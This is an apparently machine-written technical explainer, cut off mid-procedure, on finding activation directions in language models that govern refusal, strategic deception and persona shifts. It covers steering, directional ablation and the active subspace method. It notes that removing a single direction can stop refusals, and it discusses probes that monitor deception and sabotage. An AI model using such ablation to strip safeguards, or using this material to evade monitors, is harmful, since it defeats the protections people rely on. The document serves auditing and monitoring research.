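# Finding the few activation directions that control refusal, deception and persona in language models

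## What it means for a few directions to control a behaviour

The active subspace method finds the few directions, among thousands, along which a function changes most. Researchers can use it to look for the directions in a large language model's internal state that govern a behaviour, such as refusing a request, deceiving a user or dropping the default assistant character. The method takes the gradient of a number that measures the behaviour (the vector of its slopes along each coordinate) on many inputs, averages the outer products of the gradients, and keeps the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. Simpler methods with the same aim need only two averages or a linear classifier.

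### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the vector after layer $\ell$ as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of all blocks up to that layer. At token position $t$ this is

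$$h_t^{\ell} = e_t + \sum_{j \le \ell} \left(a_t^{j} + m_t^{j}\right),$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding, $a_t^j$ the attention output and $m_t^j$ the feed-forward output of layer $j$. An activation is this vector at one layer and one position, written $h$ when the layer and position are clear. It has $d$ coordinates, and $d$ is a design choice. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), on Meta's open models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on those of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, give typical sizes:

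| Model | Layers | Numbers per activation ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 4,096 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 7,168 |

A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 32,000 activations in the smallest Llama 3 model, or about 131 million numbers. Counting is harder in the DeepSeek models because their residual stream is four times as wide as the input to each layer. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a direction could be defined in the 28,672 numbers of the stream or in the 7,168 that a layer takes in, so an experimenter has to specify which.

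After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by a dot product, $u_i^{\top}h$, between the final activation $h$ and a stored vector $u_i$ for token $i$. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured how much of the residual stream lies close to this readout in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, the region nearest the predicted token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, however wide the model was. The output does not depend on that region alone, because disturbing the thousands of remaining dimensions also changed what the models wrote.

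### The linear representation hypothesis

The search for control directions relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this wording, the best known, to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. A feature here is any concept or relation that someone tries to measure or change inside the model. If truthfulness were such a feature, it would have a vector $v$, the dot product $v^{\top}h$ with the activation $h$ would measure how strongly it was present, and adding more of $v$ to $h$ would strengthen it.

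The linear representation hypothesis is still a hypothesis, and people use the name for claims of very different strength. The strong form holds that all features are directions, and the weak form that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form, and Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, advises safety researchers against relying on the idea at all. The weak form is hard to refute but also hard to use, because success with one feature in one model is little evidence about other features or models. The result can also depend on which feature researchers test for. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on moves of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers reading its activations were only 62–75% accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white stone, which looked like evidence for a nonlinear code. Accuracy rose to 99%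 when the experimenters tested instead for whether the stone was "mine" or "yours".

A third version, from Park and colleagues in 2024, concerns causation and makes three claims about a concept: that the differences between matched pairs of inputs (king and queen, say) lie in one shared subspace, that a linear classifier can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved that the three agree under a suitable choice of inner product. But the proof covers only the last layer before the output, and most work on steering uses the middle layers, where researchers have to test whether a direction that measures a concept also changes it.

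### Finding a direction

Most of the directions in use come from two simple methods. Both need a set of activations $H^{+}$ from examples that show the behaviour and a set $H^{-}$ from examples that do not.

The difference of means subtracts one average from the other:

$$\Delta\mu = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-} = \frac{1}{|H^{+}|}\sum_{h \in H^{+}} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^{-}|}\sum_{h \in H^{-}} h .$$

Dividing by its length gives a unit vector $v = \Delta\mu / \lVert\Delta\mu\rVert$.

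A linear probe is a classifier that estimates the probability of the behaviour as

$$p(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that make the labels most likely. The direction is $w$ divided by its length. Unlike the difference of means, a probe takes account of how widely the examples scatter. For two bell-shaped clouds of activations with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the ideal probe direction is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, which plays down any coordinate where the examples of one class vary a lot. With several thousand coordinates and fewer examples than that, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so in practice the experimenter adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to it, or penalises large weights.

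### Changing a direction

Additive steering pushes the activation along a unit vector while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

The size of $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the push goes along the direction or against it. To steer in a subspace of $k$ directions, we add $Vc$ to the activation, where $V$ is a $d \times k$ matrix with orthonormal columns and $c$ holds one strength per direction.

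Directional ablation removes whatever the activation already has along $v$:

$$h' = h - v v^{\top} h .$$

The number $v^{\top}h$ is the component of $h$ along $v$. The formula subtracts that much of $v$ from $h$, so $v^{\top}h' = 0$. For a subspace, the formula becomes $h' = h - VV^{\top}h$. The columns of $V$ must be orthonormal, because if they overlapped, the formula would subtract their shared part more than once.

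Steering tests whether adding more of the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. A difference-of-means direction for refusal passed both tests in the 2024 post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*.

Adding a direction to a model's activations and ablating it can both give misleading results. A strong enough push in almost any direction changes what a model writes, usually for the worse, so a fair comparison has to hold the damage constant. Sadeghi and Becker measure how far each push shifts the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences (the average Kullback–Leibler divergence) and compare directions at the same shift. They also scale $\alpha$, the strength of the push, by the length of the activation, which differs greatly between models. Ablation has no strength to tune, but it sets the component along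 the direction $v$ to zero, which may be an unusual value. If ordinary text has an average component of 5 along $v$, ablation changes the activations on ordinary text too.

### Reading a behaviour and controlling it

Detecting a behaviour from a direction is different from changing the behaviour by changing the direction. A toy model shows how one can be possible without the other.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $h = (h_1, h_2)$. Later layers use only $h_1$ to decide whether to refuse, so the behaviour score, which measures how strongly the model refuses, is $f(h) = h_1$. The coordinate $h_2$ tracks the prompt's topic, and no later layer uses it. Both coordinates average $+1$ on harmful prompts and $-1$ on harmless ones, but the noise in $h_1$ has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise in $h_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference of means is $\Delta\mu = (2, 2)$.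 The ideal probe direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = (2, 200)$, which is almost parallel to the $h_2$ axis.

| Unit direction | Prompts sorted correctly | Change in refusal score per unit added |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ axis: $(1, 0)$ | 84% | 1.00 |
| Difference of means: $(0.71, 0.71)$ | 98% | 0.71 |
| Linear probe: $(0.01, 1.00)$ | almost 100% | 0.01 |

The probe is the best detector in the table but is nearly useless for controlling refusal. Ablating the $h_2$ axis would not change any refusal. The direction a gradient method returns also depends on which function it differentiates. The gradient of the behaviour score $f$ is $(1, 0)$ everywhere, so a method applied to the model's behaviour would return the direction that controls refusal. The same method applied to the probe's score $w^{\top}h$ would return $w$, the direction that detects refusal.

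Detecting a concept and steering with it also differ in real models, though less cleanly. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma models. Difference of means and linear probes detected concepts almost equally well, with AUROCs (the chance that a random example with the concept scores above one without it) of 0.942 and 0.940. Difference of means steered better, scoring 0.239 against the probe's 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combined presence of the concept, fluency and attention to the instruction. Both scored far below plain prompting, which reached 0.894.

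In three models, Sadeghi and Becker found that the probe that best distinguished true answers from false ones moved the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did when side effects were equal. For positive and negative sentiment, however, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. So a gap between detecting a concept and steering it is common, but its size depends on the concept, and only a steering test can measure it.

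Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an account of where the gap comes from. They measure a concept by the probability the model gives to words that express it; for refusal, these would include "cannot" and "won't". For a small push $v$, the change in that probability is approximately a product of three factors:

$$\sigma_p(J_h v)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c,\, J_h v).$$

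In this formula $p$ is the model's distribution over next tokens, $J_h$ is the matrix of slopes of the output scores with respect to the activation, $r_c$ marks the words that express the concept, and $\sigma_p$ and $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation under $p$. The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the output. The second, responsiveness, is small when the context gives the concept's words almost no probability or nearly all of it. The third, alignment, is whether the change favours those words or others. Across four model families and 50 concepts, low capacity cut the effect of a push by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that pushing along a concept's own direction suppressed the concept.

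In the same experiments, difference-of-means vectors had 26% more capacity than probes. The output's sensitivity was concentrated in a median of 23 to 47 effective directions, depending on the model, or 0.7–1.2% of the residual stream. But the sensitive subspace changed between contexts, so a few directions at each prompt can add up to many over all prompts. The active subspace method averages over prompts, so it finds a small subspace only if those directions largely overlap.

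A direction can also give a perfect readout even though steering along it has no measurable effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a linear readout that recovered the truth from a model's activations without error. At small strengths, steering along the fitted direction had no effect in two of the experimental arms. In one of these arms, the reward-trained model answered a rival truthfully in none of 1,000 episodes at any strength tested. That model never told a rival the truth without steering either, so the test could only have detected an increase in truthful answers. *Representation Without Control* (2026) concludes that readout and steering together make a stronger test than either alone.

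### Refusal, deception and persona shifts

A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the prompt asks. It is the easiest of the three behaviours to score, because a program can look for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or compare the probabilities of refusing and complying words.

Deception is harder to define. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) describes a range that runs from a model inventing a citation because training rewarded text that looks like one, to a model selecting misleading outputs because they advance an objective. Here, "deception" means the second kind, strategic deception, unless an experiment used the term more loosely. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a model that understands its situation might try to defeat the tools that work for ordinary errors, which is a reason to look inside the model for strategic deception.

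A persona shift is a move away from a model's default character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links that character to a direction in activation space and reports that a model can leave the character under deliberate prompting or drift from it in some ordinary conversations.

Developers and auditors can use a small subspace tied to one of these behaviours in three ways. The first is monitoring, which takes little extra compute because the model has already computed its activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) paired a probe for cyberattack requests with a language model that checked only the uncertain cases. The pair made better predictions than the language model alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, and the work informed the safeguards on Google's deployed Gemini models. However, probes trained on short texts did badly on long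 ones. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that probes for sabotage by the model itself beat every text monitor that was given only the model's actions, though false alarms remained a problem. A direction can be useful for monitoring without controlling the behaviour, as long as the two remain correlated.

Intervening on a direction changes a behaviour only if the direction controls that behaviour. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown" on factual questions, the models declined to answer 18–44 percentage points more of the questions they had answered wrongly with low consistency, but only 2–5 points more of those they had consistently answered wrongly.

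The last use is to check what safety training did. If removing one direction out of 4,096 stops a model from refusing, then the training left refusal dependent on that direction, and an auditor would want to know that before release. A small subspace makes the check feasible, because an auditor can test five directions individually and in combination, but not thousands. The directions must control refusal for this to work, because an auditor can't learn what refusal depends on from a direction that merely accompanies it.

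The active subspace method raises three questions. Does it find directions that control refusal, deception and persona? Do those directions do better than a difference of means or a linear probe, which take far less compute? When does the method fail, and how would an experimenter notice?

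## The active subspace method step by step

The method needs a function $f$ that turns $d$ numbers into one, and inputs at which we can compute the gradient of $f$. In a language model, the input would be an activation and $f$ would be a behaviour score. The mathematics is the same for any smooth function, and functions of two variables are enough to show how the method works and where its results can be misleading.

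### The average gradient outer product

At an input $x$, the slope of $f$ along any unit vector $v$ is the dot product of $v$ with the gradient, $v^{\top}\nabla f(x)$. The outer product $\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^{\top}$ is a $d \times d$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the gradient's $i$th coordinate times its $j$th. Averaging this matrix over inputs with probability density $\rho$ gives the average gradient outer product, or AGOP matrix:

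$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}\right] = \int \nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^{\top}\rho(x)\,dx .$$

$C$ is symmetric and $v^{\top}Cv$ is never negative, so $C$ has an eigendecomposition

$$C = W\Lambda W^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d), \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d \ge 0,$$

where the columns $w_1,\dots,w_d$ of $W$ are orthonormal eigenvectors. The active subspace of dimension $k$ is the span of the first $k$ of them.

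Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active Subspace Methods in Theory and Practice*, prove that each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope of $f$ along its eigenvector. The proof takes one line. Since $Cw_i = \lambda_i w_i$ and $w_i$ has length one,

$$\lambda_i = w_i^{\top} C w_i = \mathbb{E}\left[w_i^{\top}\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}w_i\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(w_i^{\top}\nabla f)^2\right].$$

The same calculation works for any unit vector $v$. Its mean squared slope is

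$$v^{\top}Cv = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v^{\top}w_i)^2 ,$$

and because the weights $(v^{\top}w_i)^2$ add up to one, this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. No direction can therefore have a larger mean squared slope than $w_1$. Among the directions perpendicular to $w_1$, the largest belongs to $w_2$, and so on down the list. If an eigenvalue is zero, the slope along its eigenvector is zero at every input, and $f$ does not change in that direction at all.

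### Active and inactive coordinates

Suppose we keep $k$ directions. Put the first $k$ eigenvectors in a matrix $W_1$ and the rest in $W_2$, and define new coordinates

$$y = W_1^{\top}x, \qquad z = W_2^{\top}x, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad x = W_1y + W_2z .$$

The $k$ numbers in $y$ are the active coordinates and the $d-k$ numbers in $z$ are the inactive ones. So far this is only a rotation, and it loses nothing. By the chain rule the gradient with respect to $y$ is $W_1^{\top}\nabla f$. The squared length of a vector equals the trace of its outer product, so

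$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_y f\rVert^2 = \mathrm{trace}(W_1^{\top}CW_1) = \lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k ,$$

and in the same way $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_z f\rVert^2 = \lambda_{k+1}+\dots+\lambda_d$. The eigenvalues divide the total mean squared slope between the two groups of coordinates. "Inactive" is a matter of degree: unless the trailing eigenvalues are exactly zero, $f$ still depends on $z$, only less steeply on average.

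### A function with one active direction

Constantine and colleagues illustrate the idea with $f(x_1,x_2) = \exp(0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2)$, with inputs spread evenly over the square $[-1,1]^2$. This function depends only on the single combination $0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$, but varying one coordinate at a time doesn't reveal that. At the origin, where $f$ is 1, a step of 0.1 along $x_1$ raises it to 1.0725, and the same step along $x_2$ raises it to 1.0305. These changes show only that both inputs matter and that $x_1$ matters more.

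The gradient makes the combination visible, because it is a multiple of the same vector everywhere:

$$\nabla f = f(x)\begin{pmatrix}0.7\\0.3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[f^2]\begin{pmatrix}0.49 & 0.21\\0.21 & 0.09\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average of $e^{cx}$ over $[-1,1]$ is $\sinh(c)/c$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \frac{\sinh 1.4}{1.4}\cdot\frac{\sinh 0.6}{0.6} \approx 1.360 \times 1.061 \approx 1.443, \qquad C \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.707 & 0.303\\0.303 & 0.130\end{pmatrix}.$$

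This matrix has rank one. Its leading eigenvector is $(0.7, 0.3)$ scaled to unit length, or $(0.92, 0.39)$, with eigenvalue $1.443 \times (0.49 + 0.09) \approx 0.84$. The other eigenvector is $(0.39, -0.92)$, with eigenvalue 0. Moving from the origin to $(0.7, 0.3)$ raises $f$ from 1 to 1.79, while moving the same distance to $(0.3, -0.7)$ leaves it at 1.

### Ridge functions and quadratic functions

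The exponential is an example of a ridge function, $f(x) = g(a^{\top}x)$, which depends on its input only through one dot product. Its gradient is $g'(a^{\top}x)\,a$, so $C = \mathbb{E}[(g')^2]\,aa^{\top}$. One gradient is enough to find the active direction, as long as $g'$ is not zero at the chosen input. Constantine and Gleich (2014) note in *Computing Active Subspaces with Monte Carlo* that this extends to several directions: if $f(x) = g(A^{\top}x)$ and $A$ has $k$ columns, then $C$ has rank at most $k$ and the active subspace lies in the span of those columns.

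A linear probe is a ridge function too, so its active subspace is the line along its weight vector. The method can find something new only in a function whose gradient changes direction between inputs.

The simplest such function is a quadratic, $f(x) = x^{\top}Ax$ with $A$ symmetric. Its gradient is $2Ax$, and

$$C = 4A\,\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]\,A .$$

For independent standard normal inputs, $\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]$ is the identity matrix, so $C = 4A^2$. Each eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $a_i$ is therefore an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $4a_i^2$. If $f$ curves upward along one eigenvector with $a_i = 3$ and downward along another with $a_i = -3$, both have eigenvalue 36 in $C$.

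If $A$ is the identity, $f$ is the squared length $\lVert x\rVert^2$ and all the eigenvalues of $C$ are equal. Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, give this as an example of a function with no active subspace. Its value still depends only on the length of $x$, but that length is not a linear combination of the inputs. Equal eigenvalues therefore rule out a small linear subspace, but $f$ may still have a simple nonlinear structure.

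### Slopes that cancel on average

Consider $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ with independent standard normal inputs. The gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, and its average is $(0,0)$. Raising $x_1$ increases $f$ when $x_2$ is positive and decreases it when $x_2$ is negative, and the two cases are equally common. Someone who averaged the gradients and looked for a direction in the result would find none. The AGOP matrix is

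$$C = \mathbb{E}\begin{pmatrix}x_2^2 & x_1x_2\\ x_1x_2 & x_1^2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so both eigenvalues are 1 and the active subspace is the whole plane. In two dimensions that is no great discovery. But if $f$ took 4,096 inputs and used only $x_1$ and $x_2$, the average gradient would still be zero, while $C$ would have two eigenvalues of 1 and 4,094 of 0, and the method would pick out the right plane.

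The reason is a standard identity for second moments:

$$C = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f]\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f]^{\top} + \mathrm{Cov}(\nabla f).$$

An average gradient captures only the first term. $C$ also contains the second, so it keeps directions whose effects cancel across inputs. This matters for language models because the same push can have opposite effects in different contexts, as Shafran and Geva found. A direction that raises a behaviour score on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half would have an average slope near zero but could still have a large eigenvalue.

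Squaring the slopes loses their sign. If $w$ is an eigenvector, so is $-w$, with the same eigenvalue, and a numerical solver may return either. An experimenter who wants to steer has to restore the sign afterwards, either by choosing the version of $w$ for which $w^{\top}\mathbb{E}[\nabla f]$ is positive, or by pushing both ways and measuring the result. A simple ratio shows whether the choice means anything:

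$$s = \frac{(w^{\top}\mathbb{E}[\nabla f])^2}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue of $w$. The ratio is 1 if the slope along $w$ is the same at every input and 0 if the slopes cancel completely. For the exponential function it is 0.84 (the match with the eigenvalue is a coincidence). For $x_1x_2$ it is 0 for every direction in the plane, and no choice of sign is right. A small push along $(0.71, 0.71)$ raises $x_1x_2$ at half of the inputs and lowers it at the rest. To control such a function, one has to look at the input before deciding which way to push.

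### The cost of ignoring the inactive coordinates

If the trailing eigenvalues are small, it should be possible to predict $f$ from the active coordinates alone. The best prediction in mean square is the conditional average $F(x) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid y]$, which averages $f$ over all inputs with the same active coordinates $y$. Constantine and colleagues bound its error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-F)^2\right] \le c_{\mathrm P}\,(\lambda_{k+1}+\dots+\lambda_d).$$

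The proof fixes $y$, so the difference $f - F$ averages to zero over $z$. Its mean square can then be large only if it is steep somewhere. A Poincaré inequality bounds this mean square by a constant $c_{\mathrm P}$ times the mean squared slope. Averaging over $y$ turns the mean squared slope into $\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_z f\rVert^2$, which is the sum of the trailing eigenvalues.

The bound needs a differentiable $f$ whose values and slopes have finite mean squares. It also needs a known input density for which the distribution of $z$ given $y$ satisfies the Poincaré inequality, with one constant that works for every $y$. Constantine and colleagues took the constant to depend only on the density and its domain, but *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* (Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth, 2019) showed that this is generally incorrect. For standard normal inputs the constant is 1, and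 for normal inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ it is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. For independent exponential inputs, which have heavier tails, it can be arbitrarily large. Teixeira Parente and colleagues still obtain a bound in that case, but the error shrinks more slowly as the trailing eigenvalues shrink.

Even for well-behaved inputs, the constant in the error bound can grow with the dimension $d$. For inputs spread evenly over a cube, Nobile, Raviola and Tempone (2025), in *A function approximation algorithm using multilevel active subspaces*, give a constant that grows as $\sqrt{d}$ for the unsquared error, and hence as $d$ for the squared error used here. They conclude that the method suits normal inputs better. Experimenters working with a language model have samples of its activations but no formula for their density, so they cannot compute the constant. The bound therefore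 explains why small trailing eigenvalues are a good sign for language models, but it does not guarantee any particular accuracy.

The bound can also be loose, and this affects which directions the method selects. The table shows two functions of standard normal inputs, for which $c_{\mathrm P} = 1$, with one direction kept for each.

| Function | Direction kept | Its eigenvalue | Bound on the error | Actual error |
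|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1x_2$ | $(0.71, 0.71)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 + 0.6x_2^2$ | $(0, 1)$ | 1.44 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1 + 0.6x_2^2$ | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 1.44 | 0.72 |

For $x_1x_2$, the diagonal direction predicts twice as well as the $x_1$ axis by this measure, but the two have the same eigenvalue. For $x_1 + 0.6x_2^2$, the method ranks the worse direction first. Schwab, Westermann and Zech (2026) point out in *Operator Surrogates* that finding the subspace with the smallest actual error is usually a nonconvex problem and hard to solve. The leading eigenvectors of $C$ minimise the bound instead, which is an easier problem.

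Lee (2019) modifies the method by adding the outer product of the average gradient to $C$ once more. According to Musayeva and Binois (2024), in *Shared Active Subspace for Multivariate Vector-Valued Functions*, this works well for quadratic functions with a linear trend, such as $x_1 + 0.6x_2^2$. The average gradient of this function is $(1, 0)$, so the modification raises the eigenvalue of the $x_1$ axis from 1 to 2. The eigenvalue of the $x_2$ axis stays at 1.44, so $x_1$ now correctly ranks first.

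A more extreme case is $x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000x_2)$. The sine term changes the function by at most 0.01, but its mean squared slope is 50, compared with 1 for the $x_1$ term. So in practice, $f$ has to be differentiable, and its slopes also have to reflect how it changes over the distances that someone intends to move.

A small bound doesn't imply that ablating the inactive coordinates would leave $f$ nearly unchanged. The function $F$ averages over those coordinates, while ablation sets them to zero, and an input with $z = 0$ may be unlike any input that is likely under $\rho$.

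### Estimating the matrix from sampled gradients

The definition of $C$ is an integral over $d$ dimensions, which is out of reach for large $d$. Constantine and Gleich analyse the obvious substitute, a Monte Carlo estimate:

1. Draw $M$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_M$ independently from $\rho$.
2. Compute the gradient $g_j = \nabla f(x_j)$ at each.
3. Average the outer products: $\hat C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} g_jg_j^{\top}$.
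4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $\hat C$.

With activations of 4,096 numbers, $\hat C$ has about 16.8 million entries. There is no need to build it. Stack the gradients as the columns of a matrix and take its singular value decomposition (SVD):

$$G = \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\,[\,g_1 \;\cdots\; g_M\,] = \hat W S V^{\top}, \qquad \hat C = GG^{\top} = \hat W S^2\hat W^{\top}.$$

The left singular vectors of $G$ are the eigenvectors of $\hat C$, and the squared singular values are its eigenvalues. For 200 gradients, $G$ has only about 0.8 million entries. The calculation is like principal component analysis (PCA) of the gradients, but it must not subtract their mean. Subtracting the mean would leave only the covariance term of $C$, which is zero for a linear function because its gradient is the same everywhere.

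$\hat C$ has rank at most $M$, so $M$ gradients can never reveal more than $M$ directions. To estimate the first $k$ eigenvalues, Constantine and Gleich recommend

$$M = \alpha\,k\ln d, \qquad 2 \le \alpha \le 10 .$$

For ten eigenvalues this means 166 to 832 gradients when $d$ is 4,096, and 194 to 970 when $d$ is 16,384. Quadrupling the model's width therefore requires only a sixth more gradients. The inputs have to be independent, so token positions from one long prompt don't count as separate samples.

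Holodnak, Ipsen and Smith (2018), in *A Probabilistic Subspace Bound with Application to Active Subspaces*, removed the dimension from the theory altogether. In its place they use the stable rank of the gradient matrix, $r = (\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d)/\lambda_1$, which is a soft count of the directions in use. It is 1 for a ridge function and 2 for $x_1x_2$, however many unused inputs there are. If no gradient is longer than $L$ and

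$$M \ge \frac{8}{3\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{L^2}{\lambda_1}\cdot\ln\frac{4r}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in $\hat C$ is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\lambda_1$. (The size of the error here is the largest amount by which it can stretch a unit vector.) *Multifidelity Dimension Reduction via Active Subspaces* (2018) also derives a sample size that depends on the intrinsic dimension, and reports experiments with up to two thousand inputs.

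The factor $L^2/\lambda_1$ deserves as much attention as the stable rank. It is large when a few inputs have much steeper gradients than the rest, and a modest sample may miss all of them. Constantine and colleagues warn that if $f$ varies only in a small part of its domain, sampled gradients may not reveal the true directions.

### Why the eigenvalue gap matters

A small error in $\hat C$ can cause a large error in its eigenvectors when the eigenvalues are close together. Suppose the true matrix is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.9, and sampling adds an error of 0.05 to each off-diagonal entry. The leading eigenvector turns by 22.5 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 1 and 0.1 instead, the same error turns it by only 3.2 degrees.

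The general result concerns the angle $\theta$ between the true and the estimated subspace (the largest one, if there are several). If the error in $\hat C$ is at most $\varepsilon\lambda_1$ and $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the gap, then

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{4\,\varepsilon\,\lambda_1}{\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1}} .$$

The formula depends only on the eigenvalue gap at the edge of the subspace, not on gaps within it. This is why, as Constantine and Gleich observe, a two-dimensional active subspace can be easier to estimate than a one-dimensional one. The function $x_1x_2$ with 4,096 inputs is the limiting case. Its first two eigenvalues are equal, so the estimated leading eigenvector can point anywhere in the $x_1$-$x_2$ plane and will vary between samples. But the gap at the edge of the plane is the largest possible, from 1 to 0, and any two gradients that are not parallel determine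 the plane exactly.

Comparing single eigenvectors from two runs can therefore give a false impression of instability. A better measure is the distance between the subspaces,

$$\lVert W_1W_1^{\top} - \hat W_1\hat W_1^{\top}\rVert = \sin\theta,$$

which runs from 0 to 1. The true subspace is unknown, so Constantine and Gleich estimate the distance with a bootstrap: they draw new sets of gradients from the original set, with replacement, recompute the subspace for each, and measure how far it moves. Distances near 1 mean that the sample does not determine the subspace. The position of the gap is also one guide to how many directions to keep, though it cannot establish that they control a behaviour.

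Combining the angle formula with the sample-size bound gives a very conservative guarantee. For the exponential function on the square, $L^2/\lambda_1$ is about 5.1 and the stable rank is 1. The formula then requires about 88,000 gradients for 95% confidence that the estimated direction is within 6 degrees of the true one, although a single gradient gives the direction exactly. Holodnak and colleagues describe their bounds as conceptual, partly because $L$ and the eigenvalues are unknown in advance. The bounds are useful for showing that the required number of gradients grows with the square of the inverse gap and hardly at all with the number of inputs.

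An error in the subspace also weakens the prediction of $f$. If the estimated eigenvectors are off by $\eta$ (the norm of $W - \hat W$), Constantine and colleagues show that the error bound becomes

$$c_{\mathrm P}\left(\eta\sqrt{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k} + \sqrt{\lambda_{k+1}+\dots+\lambda_d}\right)^2 .$$

The large eigenvalues now add to the bound because the coordinates that the prediction leaves out include part of the steep directions. If the active eigenvalues sum to 1 and the inactive ones sum to 0.01, an error of $\eta = 0.1$ raises the bound from 0.01 to 0.04 times the constant.

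### The difference from PCA

PCA also keeps the leading eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, but that matrix is the covariance of the inputs, which doesn't depend on $f$. Schwab and colleagues note that an input direction can therefore have a large variance and still be useless, because $f$ is constant along it. For example, let $x_1$ have a standard deviation of 10 and $x_2$ a standard deviation of 1, and let $f = x_2$. PCA returns the $x_1$ axis, which accounts for 99% of the variance of the inputs. The AGOP matrix has 0 and 1 on its diagonal, so the active subspace is the $x_2$ axis.

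In PCA the discarded eigenvalues add up to exactly the mean squared error of reconstructing the inputs, while in the active subspace method they only bound the error in $f$, up to a constant. PCA also takes less compute because it needs no gradients. Another drawback of $C$ is that it measures slope per unit of each coordinate, so it depends on the units.

### Where the method came from

Statisticians studied the matrix first. Samarov's *Exploring Regression Structure Using Nonparametric Functional Estimation* (1993) treated it as one of several averages of derivatives that reveal the structure of a regression function. *Lecture4 Active Subspaces*, a set of university lecture slides, traces the underlying concept back to Reid's 1977 work on identifiable subspaces in control theory. The name "active subspace" comes from engineering. Russi's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Quantification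 with Experimental Data and Complex System Models* (2010), used active subspaces to study simulations of chemical kinetics. Constantine and colleagues adopted the term and provided the error theory.

Engineers wanted to replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation in a few variables. Constantine and Diaz list uses of the method in aircraft shape design, solar cells, lithium-ion batteries and the spread of Ebola, in models with 5 to 100 inputs. An activation in Llama 3 8B has about 40 times as many coordinates as the largest of these models has inputs, so these uses are only indirect evidence that the method will work on activations.

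The two fields also obtained their gradients differently. An engineer can differentiate the simulation directly, while a statistician has only pairs of inputs and noisy outputs, but can fit a kernel model to them and differentiate the fit, as Constantine and Gleich describe. Both approaches are possible with language models. An experimenter can differentiate the model's output with respect to its activations, or train a classifier on the activations and differentiate the classifier.

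## Taking gradients of the model's own behaviour

For a fixed prompt, layer and token position, the rest of the forward pass maps the activation $h$ at that position to a behaviour score $f(h)$. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of the score along every coordinate of $h$. This method requires prompts and a score, but no classifier.

### The procedure and its cost

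In Llama 3 8B, a run at layer 16, halfway through the model, could go like this:

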